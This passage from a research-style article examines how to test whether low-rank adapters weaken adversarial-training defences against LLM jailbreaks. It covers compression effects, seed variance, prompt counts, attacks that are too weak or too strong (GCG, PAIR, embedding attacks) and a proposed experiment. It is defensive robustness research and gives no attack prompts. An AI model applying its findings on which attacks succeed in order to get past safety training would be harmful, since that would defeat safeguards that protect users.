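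*MIXAT* reports how much compression matters for two defences on Zephyr 7B:

| Defence | Weights in training | Weights in testing | ALO-ASR | XSTest compliance | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 4-bit | 4-bit | 67.5% | 50.0% | 54.5 |
| | Uncompressed | 4-bit | 87.5% | 47.6% | 55.0 |
| | Uncompressed | Uncompressed | 90.0% | 50.8% | 56.9 |
| MIXAT | 4-bit | 4-bit | 15.0% | 74.0% | 55.8 |
| | Uncompressed | 4-bit | 15.0% | 55.2% | 56.3 |
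| | Uncompressed | Uncompressed | 22.5% | 54.8% | 57.9 |

CAT's usual 4-bit set-up looks 22.5 points more robust than the uncompressed one, although both train adapters. A study that compared the usual set-up with an uncompressed full update could wrongly attribute that difference to low rank. Chance may explain part of the gap, since each rate comes from 40 requests. The simplest remedy is to leave the frozen weights uncompressed in every arm, which takes about 12 GB more memory for a model with 8 billion parameters.

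### Variation between runs

*MIXAT* also gives results for attacking the same Zephyr 7B model three times and for training the model three times with different random seeds.

| What they repeated | Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on one CAT model | PAIR success | 42.5% | 17.5% | 5.0% |
| | ALO-ASR | 70.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Attacks on one MIXAT model | ALO-ASR | 12.5% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
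| Training with MIXAT | ALO-ASR | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| | XSTest compliance | 88.4% | 74.0% | 62.8% |
| | Average of three multiple-choice tests | 64.4% | 63.8% | 64.2% |

ALO-ASR varied by 30 points between attacks on the same CAT model. If each model is attacked only once, a difference of that size between two adapter ranks could be due to chance. The variation was smaller for the MIXAT model, and an undefended model had an ALO-ASR of 100% every time.

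Training seeds had their largest effect on over-refusal. The three MIXAT models had the same ALO-ASR and nearly the same multiple-choice scores, but their compliance with safe prompts differed by more than 25 points. The choice of prompts cannot explain this difference, because every model answered the same 250. With only one training run per arm, it is therefore hard to test whether adapters reduce over-refusal.

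The standard deviation of those three compliance scores is 12.8 points. If that is typical, an experimenter would need about 26 training runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, or about 7 for a 20-point difference. These numbers are rough because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The extra runs are affordable. *MIXAT* reports a training cost of about $11 per run on Zephyr 7B, so 26 runs would cost under $300, and evaluating on XSTest requires no attack.

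### How many harmful prompts a test needs

Attacks take a lot of compute, so many evaluations use few prompts. An ALO-ASR of 12.5% on 40 prompts means five successes, and the 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 5.5% to 26%. A score of zero is uncertain as well. *MIXAT* reports one test that used only direct requests and four automated attacks (PAP, TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN). None of these succeeded against the MIXAT model on the usual 40 prompts, but at least one succeeded on 6.7% of 240 prompts.

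Suppose that the true attack success rates are 10% for a full update and 15% for an adapter. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs

$$n\approx\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\approx 685$$

prompts, where $p_1=0.10$, $p_2=0.15$ and $\bar p$ is their average. HarmBench's test set has only 240 prompts outside the copyright category.

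Testing both models on the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. Only prompts on which one model fails and the other holds out then help show which is safer. If every prompt that breaks the full model also breaks the adapted one, the models disagree on 5% of prompts and about 155 prompts are enough. If 7% break only the adapted model and 2% break only the full one, the number rises to about 280. If the two models fail independently, pairing gives no benefit. Random variation in the attacks creates extra disagreements, so running each attack several times makes pairing more useful.

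*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* uses a paired analysis to compare defences across five models and six attacks, with 200 prompts for most models. It resamples the prompts with replacement 10,000 times, recalculates the difference between two defences each time, and uses the spread of those differences to give a confidence interval. The average attack success rate of the paper's defence was 2.9 points lower than CAT's, with an interval from 2.4 to 3.4. It was 0.4 points lower than LAT's, but that interval just included zero. Resampling prompts does not measure the variation between training seeds, so these intervals describe only the particular models tested.

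The paper also corrects for multiple comparisons. This matters in a rank sweep because comparing each of nine ranks with a full-parameter update at the 5% level gives up to a 37% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent.

### Attacks that are too weak or too strong

If an attack almost never works, every rank looks equally safe. The adapter experiment in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* nearly has this problem. Rank-128 adapters stayed within about 0.6 points of full training, but the four attacks tested succeeded on average only 0.6% of the time against the fully trained Llama 3 8B and 1.4% against Gemma 2 9B. The adapters are therefore unlikely to be much worse against those four attacks, but stronger attacks might still show a difference. FlipAttack, which was not included in the adapter comparison, succeeded 21.5% of the time against the fully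 trained Gemma model.

Transferred attacks, like those in the AnchorRep experiments, can also be too weak to reveal differences between ranks. In *MIXAT*, GCG suffixes optimised on the undefended Zephyr 7B never worked on the MIXAT-trained version, while suffixes optimised on the defended model worked 12.5% of the time. An experiment that reused the suffixes from the undefended model might measure a 0% success rate at every rank.

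An attack can also be so strong that it breaks every model tested. Zou and colleagues reported that embedding attacks with no limit on perturbation size succeeded 15.7% of the time against RR on Mistral and 9.6% on Llama 3. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) improved the attack and reached 100% on both. The improved attack also reached 100% on three ordinary models, so it cannot distinguish a defended model from an undefended one, let alone rank 16 from rank 64.

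An unlimited attack is still useful for checking that the attack code works, and Xhonneux and colleagues used one this way. The attack broke all their models, but the adversarially trained ones resisted better when the perturbation had a size limit. An experiment on adapter rank could raise that limit gradually and record the size at which each model starts to fail.

A comparison also needs fewer prompts when the attacks are of intermediate strength. An increase in attack success from 10% to 15% multiplies the odds of success by about 1.6, and detecting it takes 685 unpaired prompts per arm. The same odds ratio raises a 50% success rate to about 61%, which takes about 300 prompts per arm to detect.

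### A design for the missing experiment

An experiment along the following lines would avoid most of these problems:

1. Choose one defence, such as CAT on Llama 3 8B, and use the same data, loss, batch size and training attack throughout. Train adapters of rank 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 on all seven projections in every layer. For the full-parameter arm, update the same matrices and freeze everything else. Keep the frozen weights uncompressed.
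2. Give each arm the same number of tuning runs over learning rate and training length, and vary $\alpha$ at the lowest and highest ranks. On a separate set of development prompts, choose the setting with the lowest attack success rate among those that still answer at least 90% of harmless requests.
3. Retrain each arm at its chosen setting with at least seven random seeds.
4. Run new attacks against every trained model, with the same budget, judge and number of sampled answers. Include a type of attack that training did not use, and embedding attacks with several size limits.
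5. Multiply each finished update by values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.5, and plot attack success against compliance with harmless requests.

Chen and colleagues offer a way to tune the full-parameter arm with fewer full-parameter runs. If $A$ rather than $B$ starts at zero and the multiplier is 1, the best learning rate for an adapter is close to the best rate for full fine-tuning. An experimenter could find the adapter's best rate first, using runs that need less compute, and then search only near it for full fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have tested this under adversarial training, so the full-parameter arm would still need some tuning.

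The attacks would use most of the compute. *MIXAT* puts a training run on Llama 3 8B at about $8, so 18 tuning runs for each of the five adapter ranks would cost roughly $750, or somewhat more with uncompressed weights. The same paper estimates that running GCG on 240 prompts takes six days on an A100 for each model, so the design's 42 final models, before any rescaling, would need 252 days of A100 time. A practical compromise is to use embedding attacks to draw the full curves and run GCG on only a few models per arm, at the value of $\lambda$ that gives about 90% compliance.

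If the curves show higher attack success for the low-rank models than for the full model at every level of compliance with harmless requests, while rank 256 matches the full model, low rank probably limits robustness. If rank 256 also has higher attack success, the cause is more likely to be how adapters train, such as the large-batch penalty that remained when Thinking Machines raised the rank. If an adapter has the same attack success rate as the full model but complies with more harmless requests, it preserves usefulness better.

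To conclude that rank makes no difference, the experimenter would need to choose in advance the smallest difference that would matter and then show that the true difference is smaller, because curves that look the same are not enough. If attack success is near 12.5% in both arms and this margin is 5 percentage points, that takes about 750 unpaired prompts per arm.
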